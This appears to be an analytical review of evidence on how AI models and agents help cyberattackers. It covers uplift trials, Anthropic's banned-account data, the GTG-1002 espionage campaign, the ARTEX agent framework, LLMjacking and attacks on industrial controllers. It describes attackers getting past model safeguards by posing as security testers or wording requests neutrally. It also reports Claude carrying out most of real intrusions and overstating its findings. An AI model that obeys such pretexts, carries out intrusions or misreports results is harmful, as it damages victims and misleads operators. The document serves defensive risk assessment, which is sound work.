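AISI commissioned RAND to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI. The researchers sorted them into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

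The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The AI models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the steps themselves.

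On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Across skill levels and chains, the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but the novices' speed-up was not significant either. The speed comparison also excludes everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower novices to finish, their times would have made the speed-up look smaller than it was.

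By a rough calculation, the trial had too few novices to establish whether AI helped them. If novices made up half of the participants, about 39 had AI and 39 did not. With completion rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval around an 18-point gain would run from about −4 to 40 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of that size, a trial would need about 120 novices in each group. That is 240 people, more than RAND had in total.

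Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. This rules out a large difference between the groups but not a small one. In late 2025, a chatbot did not enable ordinary participants to complete a difficult attack within a day.

### Early help and persistence

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with an "execution" boost, which would improve performance across all the tasks. The trial can't separate the effect of skill from that of motivation. Participants knew whether they had AI, and those who had it may have kept going because they expected it to help.

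AI help with only the first stage of an attack can still increase the number of completed attacks. In a hypothetical case, 20 percent of novices get through the first stage and a quarter of those finish, so 5 percent succeed overall. If AI raised the first figure to 60 percent and a quarter of those still finished, 15 percent would succeed. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who needed AI to get through the first stage are likely to be weaker at the later ones.

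This is why RAND wants future measurements to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It also advises companies to keep fixing known vulnerabilities and to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help. Persistence could matter as much as skill for hijackers, because they depend on many attempts.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. A criminal using an open-weight model without such safeguards would lose less time to refusals, but the model might be weaker.

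### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND's researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total fees. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when processes stopped responding.

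Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on novices. A beginner might not recognise a stalled process, meet more refusals or give up during installation. The reported times and costs may also be a little low, because one model built on progress another model had already made on the same target. The researchers see this as a danger too, since an agent could exploit a real system that its owner had only partly repaired after an earlier attack.

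The rerun used better models than the trial and an agent instead of a chatbot, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The challenges also had no active defenders, which RAND now recommends adding. Help Net Security reported that two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardened range by December, so even the rerun no longer represents the best agents.

### When the person is the bottleneck

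A student hacking competition offers some evidence on how chatbots compare with agents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges. The participants could consult an AI assistant. The researchers analysed the 2,299 messages in their conversations with it, and also ran four agent programs on the same challenges, each with three Claude models.

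The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. Most human teams did worse, often because they wrote poor prompts or left out information the assistant needed. Some weaker participants repeated the same request, hoping for a usable answer. An agent that writes its own instructions avoids these problems, which helps explain why RAND's participants could fail at tasks that an agent later completed easily.

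Skill with AI could partly make up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Participants with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, whereas some with moderate hacking expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges. A trial that recruits "novices" without measuring their experience with AI therefore mixes two very different groups. But the competition had no randomised control group, so it can't show how much the assistant improved the students' performance.

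A larger competition, NeuroGrid, did include teams without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight attempted 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5 percent it was 1.69 times as high, and the best human-only team beat the best AI team. The AI teams' advantage was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty.

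Teams chose which group to enter. Teams that can set up an AI agent for a competition may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, so the ratio of 3.2 probably overstates AI's contribution.

A controlled study of reverse engineering, the work of figuring out how a program functions without its original code, found a similar pattern. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' work with and without an AI model. According to a summary under Basque's name, the study recorded 109 hours of work by 24 novices and 24 experts. With AI, the novices' understanding rate (a participant's score divided by the time taken) doubled to about the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing. The definition of this rate comes from *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a later test of autonomous agents on the same programs.

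The default model in that study was GPT-4o, according to *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), so the result is weak evidence of what experts could gain from current models. Understanding a program is also only one part of an attack. Still, this study, NeuroGrid and RAND's trial all suggest that less skilled people gain more from AI, though RAND's evidence is weak.

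The smallest of these studies, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), followed one undergraduate without hacking experience who attempted competition tasks with an agent framework. A single case can show where a beginner gets stuck, but it can't be used to estimate uplift.

### Capability, adoption and impact

Assessing risk requires more than a well-measured gain in a trial. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that an assessment must also cover adoption (how often attackers would use the capability) and impact (how much harm would follow). Adoption depends on whether AI lowers costs, allows more attacks at once, requires little expertise and helps attackers avoid defences. Impact depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

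Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models write convincing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free domain names closed. They infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that adoption of AI may be gradual. The inference is plausible, but counts of reports don't show whether each email became more effective.

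They also asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 technical questions. The models complied with 90 to 99 percent and answered 33 to 55 percent correctly. The researchers judged the risk moderate because these chatbots sped up known methods but didn't enable complete novices to carry out whole attacks. Those scores are now out of date, and the judgement doesn't apply to agents that can complete an attack chain for a few dollars. None of the questions covered moving between machines, so they tested little of what happens late in an attack.

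One objection, which the paper discusses, is that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. RAND's experience supports this objection, because someone who had stopped testing after the discouraging trial would have missed the change a few months later. The paper replies that researchers still have to set priorities. That is true, but agent tests are cheap, so researchers have less need to choose which capabilities to test.

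Later work has partly met their demand. RAND compared AI users with people who lacked AI, and its rerun reported costs for a publicly available product. On adoption, Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts banned for malicious activity, as described in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026). None of these sources connects a measured gain to the number of additional victims or the harm done to them. RAND calls for a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

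### The missing trial at the impact stage

No published experiment appears to have given novices 2026 models and measured whether the novices could cause harm through industrial equipment or keep hijacked computers running undetected. RAND's trial covered neither. AISI has a seven-step industrial range, but its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of agents working without people, as does PLCBench. Unpublished trials may exist, because for proprietary or security reasons researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

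A trial could fill this gap without endangering a real plant. Researchers would build a fictional plant in an isolated laboratory, with a simulated physical process and a small team of operators who could intervene. Participants would start with access already in place, so that researchers could observe the later stages even with people who would have failed to break in. Researchers would randomly assign participants to use ordinary reference material, a chatbot or an agent, and would also run the agent alone. Comparing the agent's results with and without a participant would show whether the person improved or worsened them.

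The evaluators would record whether each participant disturbed the process and sustained the harmful state before the operators regained control. For hijacking, they could use a laboratory cloud account with a harmless workload and simulated bills, and measure how many hours of computing each participant obtained before defenders cut off access. The trial would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 10 to 30 percent.

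Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers balance the groups by experience with AI, give the control group restricted computers, and let people admit to cheating without penalty so that the analysis can exclude those who did. Researchers also need a guarantee that the model will not change. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study saw the model begin to refuse far more requests after an update.

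The trial would still have limits, because recruited students and professionals don't have a criminal's motives, and a fictional plant that teaches nothing useful about real equipment is less realistic. The organisers would have to screen participants, keep the detailed methods confidential and publish results only by stage and outcome. A trial takes months, so the models it tests may be out of date when the results appear. Researchers could rerun the agent-only part on each new model at little cost, but they would need new participants to learn whether people's results had changed too.

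## What attackers have used AI for, and cases of hijacked computing

Records of misuse show what attackers have asked AI to do, whereas tests measure what it could do for them. The records cover only activity that someone was monitoring. Until early 2026, they mostly showed attackers using AI for preparation, such as writing malicious software. Later that year, investigators increasingly found AI agents carrying out the middle stages of real intrusions, sometimes within hours. Most of the harm they recorded was theft, and the clearest cases of hijacking involved stolen access to AI.

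### Anthropic's banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed description by an AI developer of what attackers have used AI for. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking with Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 stages then in the catalogue.

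| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a captured computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| The privilege escalation and impact stages | 22.5% |
| Moving between machines | 6.5% |

An account counts in this table if it used Claude for the purpose even once. The later stages look much rarer as a share of all observations. The impact stage makes up 2.8 percent, carrying data out 2.8 percent, gaining higher permissions 2.4 percent, and moving between machines 0.7 percent.

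The 2.8 percent figure probably understates AI's contribution to the harm. If a criminal has Claude write ransomware, that step is recorded as developing malicious software, and the criminal can then run the program on a victim's network without Claude. An attack may also involve dozens of attempts to avoid detection and only one act of sabotage, so impact would be a small share of the steps even if AI did everything. For hijacking, a more informative finding is that Guru and colleagues saw relatively little manipulation of cloud systems, where hijackers often work.

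Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. An account could get up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. They added these points instead of multiplying them, so an account could score highly without a known victim. They acknowledge that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

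Using Claude for hands-on work inside a network best distinguished the most dangerous users. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a predictor. It also made no difference whether people used a chatbot or a programming agent. Eighty percent had misused Claude Code, the agent that later solved RAND's challenges.

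The finding about hands-on work is partly circular, because the scoring gives the highest risk weight to activities such as moving between machines. The finding that these users were not especially skilled is still useful. If AI can do the work inside a network, a defender can no longer infer from a competent intrusion that the attacker is skilled.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. The mix of techniques changed less. Searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated removal of data by 6.2 percent, while the development of attack tools fell by 12 percent. The later stages remained a small part of the total.

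### Misuse that a developer cannot see

Anthropic can observe only what people do with Claude, and it can ban only the users it catches. Guru and colleagues selected the banned accounts with enough detail to map. Careless and very active users are therefore probably overrepresented. The sample could understate AI use in the later stages of an attack, because an attacker who writes a tool with Claude and uses it elsewhere leaves evidence only of preparation. It could also overstate that use, because people whose accounts contain a lot of detail may have used AI for more stages than most.

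Some attackers avoid detection by making each request look harmless. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a group that worded its instructions neutrally, so AI agents carried them out without the context that would have revealed an attack. Counting misuse by suspicious requests would miss much of this activity.

Google has a second source of evidence, because its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at victim organisations whichever AI model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025 AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malicious software. These are largely the same early stages of an attack that dominate Anthropic's data. In May 2026 the group described a shift towards using AI on an industrial scale.

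By November, Google had found a server running a system that compared old and new versions of software, identified the flaws an update had fixed, and wrote and ran attacks on them without human help. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, this was the first time Google had seen attackers fully automate both finding and exploiting flaws. Google distinguished this from an attack that is autonomous at every stage. The server also held tools for exploring a network after a break-in, but that doesn't show that AI used them.

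### GTG-1002

The best-documented early case of AI in the middle stages is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group posed to Claude as a security firm doing defensive testing, and Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work independently.

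The operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude Code ordinary security-testing tools. Claude scanned the targets' public services, broke in through a weakness, explored the internal network, and collected login credentials, which it used to move through the victim's cloud systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a person directed the final download. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many techniques as the campaign's 30. They attribute the danger to how the operators linked the stages together.

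If the share of work corresponds to the share of time, operators who do only 10 to 20 percent of the work could handle five to ten times as many targets. The true gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported that Claude had overstated some of its findings and claimed to have login details that did not work. The figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share of the work is also Anthropic's own estimate.

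The campaign is good evidence that an AI model available in 2025 could get through the middle stages of an attack on real organisations, at least when directed by a capable state group. RAND's trial of late 2025 could not have detected this ability, because its participants used AI only as a chatbot. The group compromised some critical infrastructure targets, but its aim was to steal information, so the campaign provides no evidence about whether the model could have stopped a service.

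### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build its own system, but less than a year later attackers could download ARTEX, a free security-testing program that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks for specialised AI agents. The agents run existing security tools and choose the next step from the results. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

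The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation. The security company Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard. Legitimate testers also use the program, so this is not a count of attackers.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets including banks, energy companies, hospitals and manufacturers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this figure describes the fastest cases and isn't an average.

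The known campaigns combine many attempts with a low success rate, which can still produce many victims. In October, a China-aligned group used ARTEX to try to break into the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, a provider of IT management software. Some reports count all of these customers as victims, but iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) separates attempts from confirmed compromises. The security company Huntress found at least 162 compromises, or about 7 percent. A Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, or about 4 percent. Both compromise counts are minimums, so the true rates may be higher.

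The FBI also believes that ARTEX enables people with minimal expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. The published cases are weaker evidence for this than for the gain in speed and volume, because established espionage groups ran two of the largest campaigns. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records, but the police have not disclosed how skilled the suspects were beforehand, which weakens the case as evidence for the FBI's view. In another South Korean campaign, which exposed the data of about 67,000 people, the banks lacked basic protections such as a second login check, so breaking in may have required little skill from the AI.

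These campaigns ended in theft, but attackers with the same privileged access could also encrypt an office network or run mining software on it, so the harm depended on the attackers' goals. The same is true of an internet provider intrusion that Microsoft linked to CyberStrikeAI, a similar tool. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers accessed subscriber records and planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes.

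Anthropic's records are also limited because the company would not have seen attackers' use of other developers' models. Among the models connected to ARTEX on the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were cheap and capable, and showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as security testing. DeepSeek's model did poorly in PLCBench, but attackers evidently found such models good enough to break into poorly protected networks.

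### Countershift

The FBI responded with Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026), all 55 FBI field offices will advise organisations, from large companies to utilities and county governments. On 1 December CISA issued an emergency bulletin about ARTEX and four similar tools, which it had seen attackers use to "accelerate and scale intrusions".

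Countershift has six themes. One is defending "at machine speed", which includes deciding in advance who may cut off an attacker's access in an emergency. Another is securing the passwords and keys that programs use, which are the kind of credentials hijackers steal. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* describes a third, operating through disruption, under which organisations plan how to keep essential services running during an attack and check that systems are safe before restoring them. Only this theme deals mainly with the impact stage. Such a plan would have helped Colonial's managers decide whether to shut down the pipeline.

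ARTEX's rapid scanning produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which helps defenders somewhat. The FBI is concerned that defenders may notice the traffic but still have too little time to organise a response.

### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is the oldest form of resource hijacking discussed here, and there is only weak evidence that AI has changed it. Investigators usually find a finished program on a victim's machine. Unless they also recover the attacker's conversations with a model, they have to guess from the style of the code whether AI helped write it.

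AI has, however, given attackers more computing power to hijack. Companies have installed many powerful processors to train and run models, and some leave the software that manages them open to the internet. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes attackers who entered through an exposed part of Ray, a program for distributing AI work across many machines, and installed mining software. They also altered the component that reports how busy a graphics processor is, to hide the extra load from the owner.

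In July, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on another route. Attackers were mining cryptocurrency by taking over gateways that pass a company's requests to AI models, in this case on Amazon's cloud. In both cases, the victim's AI equipment provided the way in or the processing power. That is a consequence of the spread of AI, but it isn't uplift unless AI also made the attacker more capable.

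### Stolen access to AI models

LLMjacking is the theft of access to paid AI models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, says the practice emerged in May 2024 and has since found an underground market that sells the stolen access at scale.

LLMjacking can cause much larger losses than mining. Google and Mandiant reported in November 2026 that fraudulent charges had exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and had reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) lists victims in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. These are the worst cases. The hijacker also earns less than the victim loses if stolen access sells at a discount.

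The intruders most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. They then obtained higher permissions, searched for more credentials and set up lasting access. These intrusions went beyond simple hijacking, which needs only one working login. An AI agent that is good at these middle stages could help a hijacker turn a minor login into a valuable one, but Google's figures don't measure how many of these intruders used AI for that purpose.

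Large bills also make LLMjacking easier to notice than mining. A miner who takes a little processing power may go unnoticed for months, whereas a sudden charge of $100,000 should set off any spending alarm. A daily limit on charges would cap the loss even if nobody noticed the theft.

### AI agents on hijacked machines

An attack by many agents costs money to run, so attackers have a reason to hijack other people's accounts or machines and avoid paying. 李 (2026), in *AI攻擊提速 FBI啟動90天全美網絡防禦行動*, reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the July attack on Hugging Face would cost about $117,000 at the prices of open models. With 1,200 agents, that is just under $100 each.

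Google has described cases that fit this pattern. SecurityBrief reports that in one, an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud, switched on AI services, rented computers and tried to raise the limits on graphics processors to keep unauthorised AI work running. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* (2026) dates what appears to be the same case to April 2026.

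A second case has clearer evidence of AI as the attacker's tool. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a team of AI agents from a programming chatbot and a set of written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents scanned for targets, fixed their own technical problems and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. DCNews adds that the system ran on compromised infrastructure, so the first victim's cloud became a base for attacking others. The agents did work that would otherwise have needed a human operator, but the attacker still had to break in first, and the reports attribute only the later steps to the agents.

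*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects an espionage group of doing this too. The group, UNC6508, is linked to China and targets academic, medical and military research, and Google suspects it of running AI models on its victims' computing power. Commercial providers' safeguards and monitoring do not cover a model run on a victim's machine. If this becomes common, developers' misuse records will omit some of the most serious users.

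### Botnets

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together, often to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Such a flood combines resource hijacking with disruption, because it uses some victims' bandwidth against another victim. Cisco Talos found someone using AI to build tools for these floods. The person at first claimed to be testing the protection of a home network.

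This is evidence that AI helped with the software, but not that it enlarged a botnet or made an attack more damaging. AI may add little to such attacks, because criminals could already rent a flood of traffic cheaply. AI would matter more if agents became good at hijacking many kinds of device, since a script that works on one model of camera or router often fails on another.

### Hijacking that stops work

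Hijackers can disrupt an organisation without meaning to. Two European cases, neither involving AI, show the risk. In 2018 investigators found mining software at a water utility. Mining is dangerous on a computer that operators use to supervise a plant, because it competes with the control software for the processor. If the computer becomes unresponsive, as MITRE warns can happen, a physical service is at risk. In 2020 the operators of several supercomputers took them offline after intrusions, so researchers could not use the machines while staff secured them.

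In the supercomputer case, the response to the intrusion caused the stoppage, as it had at Colonial. A hospital or utility that found an AI agent running on its network might also have to disconnect systems before it knew whether the intruder wanted only processing power. More hijacking could therefore cause more disruption, even if no hijacker intended it.

### Whether the volume is rising

If AI makes attacks easier, the number of victims should rise. Intrusions do seem to have risen sharply in late 2026, but the available figures don't establish that hijacking rose with them. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported large increases, though their measures differ (relayed in The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026).

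| Firm | Incidents in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | No change |

An increase at so many firms is unlikely to be chance, and it coincides with the spread of ARTEX. But these firms sell help against attacks, and a single month that followed several widely reported breaches is a poor basis for a trend. Worried customers may also have called about incidents they would once have handled themselves.

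Rapid7's figures come closest to the prediction. The lower-level intrusions it recorded rose steeply while severe ones stayed level, as one would expect if AI mainly made more attempts worthwhile. The flat count at Huntress is harder to explain, because Huntress mostly protects smaller businesses, which cheaper attacks should affect first.

Two other data series track earlier stages of attacks and don't count victims. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports Google's count of 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The US government's database of software flaws passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 in November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to 李. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and reporting and fixing a flaw makes later attacks harder.

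The closest thing to trend data on hijacking itself is the average price of stolen AI accounts, which SecurityBrief reports more than doubled during 2026. Demand must have outgrown supply, but the price could have risen whether thieves were stealing more accounts or fewer. *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, from iTnews, reports that the FBI first counted complaints mentioning AI in 2025, when it received over 22,000 with losses of $893 million. One year of data can't show a rise, and investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses.

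## Reported attacks on water, power, industry and public services

During 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in several US states and stopped a small British power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In the attacks where investigators have good evidence of AI use, the attackers stole data or tested their access, and nobody has reported that a service stopped.

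| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Furthest stage reached | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Strong: the AI developer's own records | Theft and ransom demands | No stoppage reported |
| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | Strong: the attacker's own files | Failed attempt to enter control systems | No stoppage reported |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | Statement by five US agencies | Reading and writing PLC data | No damage documented |
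| Iranian-affiliated PLC campaign, from March 2026 | None public | Altered PLC programs and operator displays | Disruption and financial loss at some victims |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | None public | Disabled PLCs | Pressure loss and flooding |
| British power plant, July 2026 | None public | Stopped generation | Four days offline |

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security investigated the campaign and recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* reports Gambit's finding that a single attacker targeted nine agencies with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records.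 The victims included the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help analyse that intrusion.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. After the attacker entered the utility's office network in January, Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when something failed. The GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured summaries in Spanish. According to Claims Journal (2026), the attacker also used ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, for example to ask how to move between machines.

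The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for tasks such as exploring the network, collecting passwords and obtaining higher permissions. All the modules used techniques that were already public, and AI mainly made the work faster. A basic program for directing captured machines became a professional one within two days, and Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours.

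The attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Without being given any industrial context, Claude identified the gateway as a possible route to the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack. The attack failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network.

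Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about operational technology. Claude therefore supplied some of the general knowledge an industrial attack needs, namely what kind of system this was and why it mattered. It did not get far enough to obtain any information about Monterrey's own pumps and valves.

The amount of uplift here is uncertain. Someone who had already noticed the gateway's login page could have looked up the product in a few minutes. Noticing one important server in a large network is harder, and Dragos judges that this usually takes a person considerably longer than the hours Claude needed. That is an expert's estimate, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI.

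The failed password attempt is also weak evidence of what the attacker could have done beyond the gateway. A better password protected Monterrey's equipment, or at least delayed the attacker, so the attempt did not test whether Claude could have operated that equipment. In Booz Allen's later test, a captured supervisory system gave the models ready access to the controllers.

The attacker took about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids from the utility, according to SOCRadar, a security company. None of this data concerned the water supply. Claims Journal reports that Gambit believed the attacker wanted the identities of government employees, that the utility did not comment, and that the state of Jalisco denied having been breached. The public account therefore depends on how two security companies interpreted the attacker's files. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial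 networks, so it benefits from its conclusion that preventive measures are no longer enough.

Dragos, however, found no new industrial technique in the material, and said that real attackers had not yet shown autonomous AI capable of disrupting infrastructure. Help Net Security dates the Dragos report to May 2026, three months before US agencies described attackers using AI against the controllers themselves.

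### AI-generated scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies warned of attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Siemens (NSA, 2026). Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), covers factories, energy companies, water utilities, chemical plants, food producers and commercial buildings.

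The agencies describe attackers who searched the internet for poorly protected PLCs and used AI to write scripts for attacking them. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools and used them to read and write data on the PLCs. They built the scripts on free software that already handled communication with the PLCs. An attacker without AI could have used the same software, so AI's contribution was the code around it.

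The agencies also conclude that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts for industrial systems. This is plausible, because in CritBench even weaker models could operate a simulated device once they had suitable tools. But the advisory doesn't identify the attackers or compare attackers with and without AI. If they were experienced state hackers, AI may have saved them time without increasing the number of people capable of such an attack.

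The agencies also judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory lists interrupted production, damaged equipment and danger to staff as possible consequences, but documents no case of any of these. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes reconnaissance, development and testing, but no confirmed destructive attacks.

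Siemens's bulletin calls this a "potential active threat", while the agencies say it is "not a theoretical risk". Siemens has a commercial reason to describe attacks on its products cautiously, and the agencies want owners to act quickly. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the attackers were active but had not been shown to cause harm.

Even so, writing to a PLC is a late stage of an attack. In PLCBench, more than half of the runs that reached this stage ended in sustained harm, though the agents had been instructed to cause it. The attackers in the advisory may have chosen not to cause damage, in which case the lack of damage reflects their intentions more than their ability.

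### Damaging attacks with no public link to AI

Other attackers did cause harm through PLCs in 2026. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI issued with six other US bodies in April and updated in July, describes a campaign that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The targets included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. Some victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss.

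The group copied the programs running on victims' PLCs, then altered or deleted parts of them and falsified what operators saw on their screens. At one victim, the altered program left the equipment's ordinary functions intact but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The FBI and CISA found that the group's changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. AI doesn't appear in the advisory's description of the group's methods.

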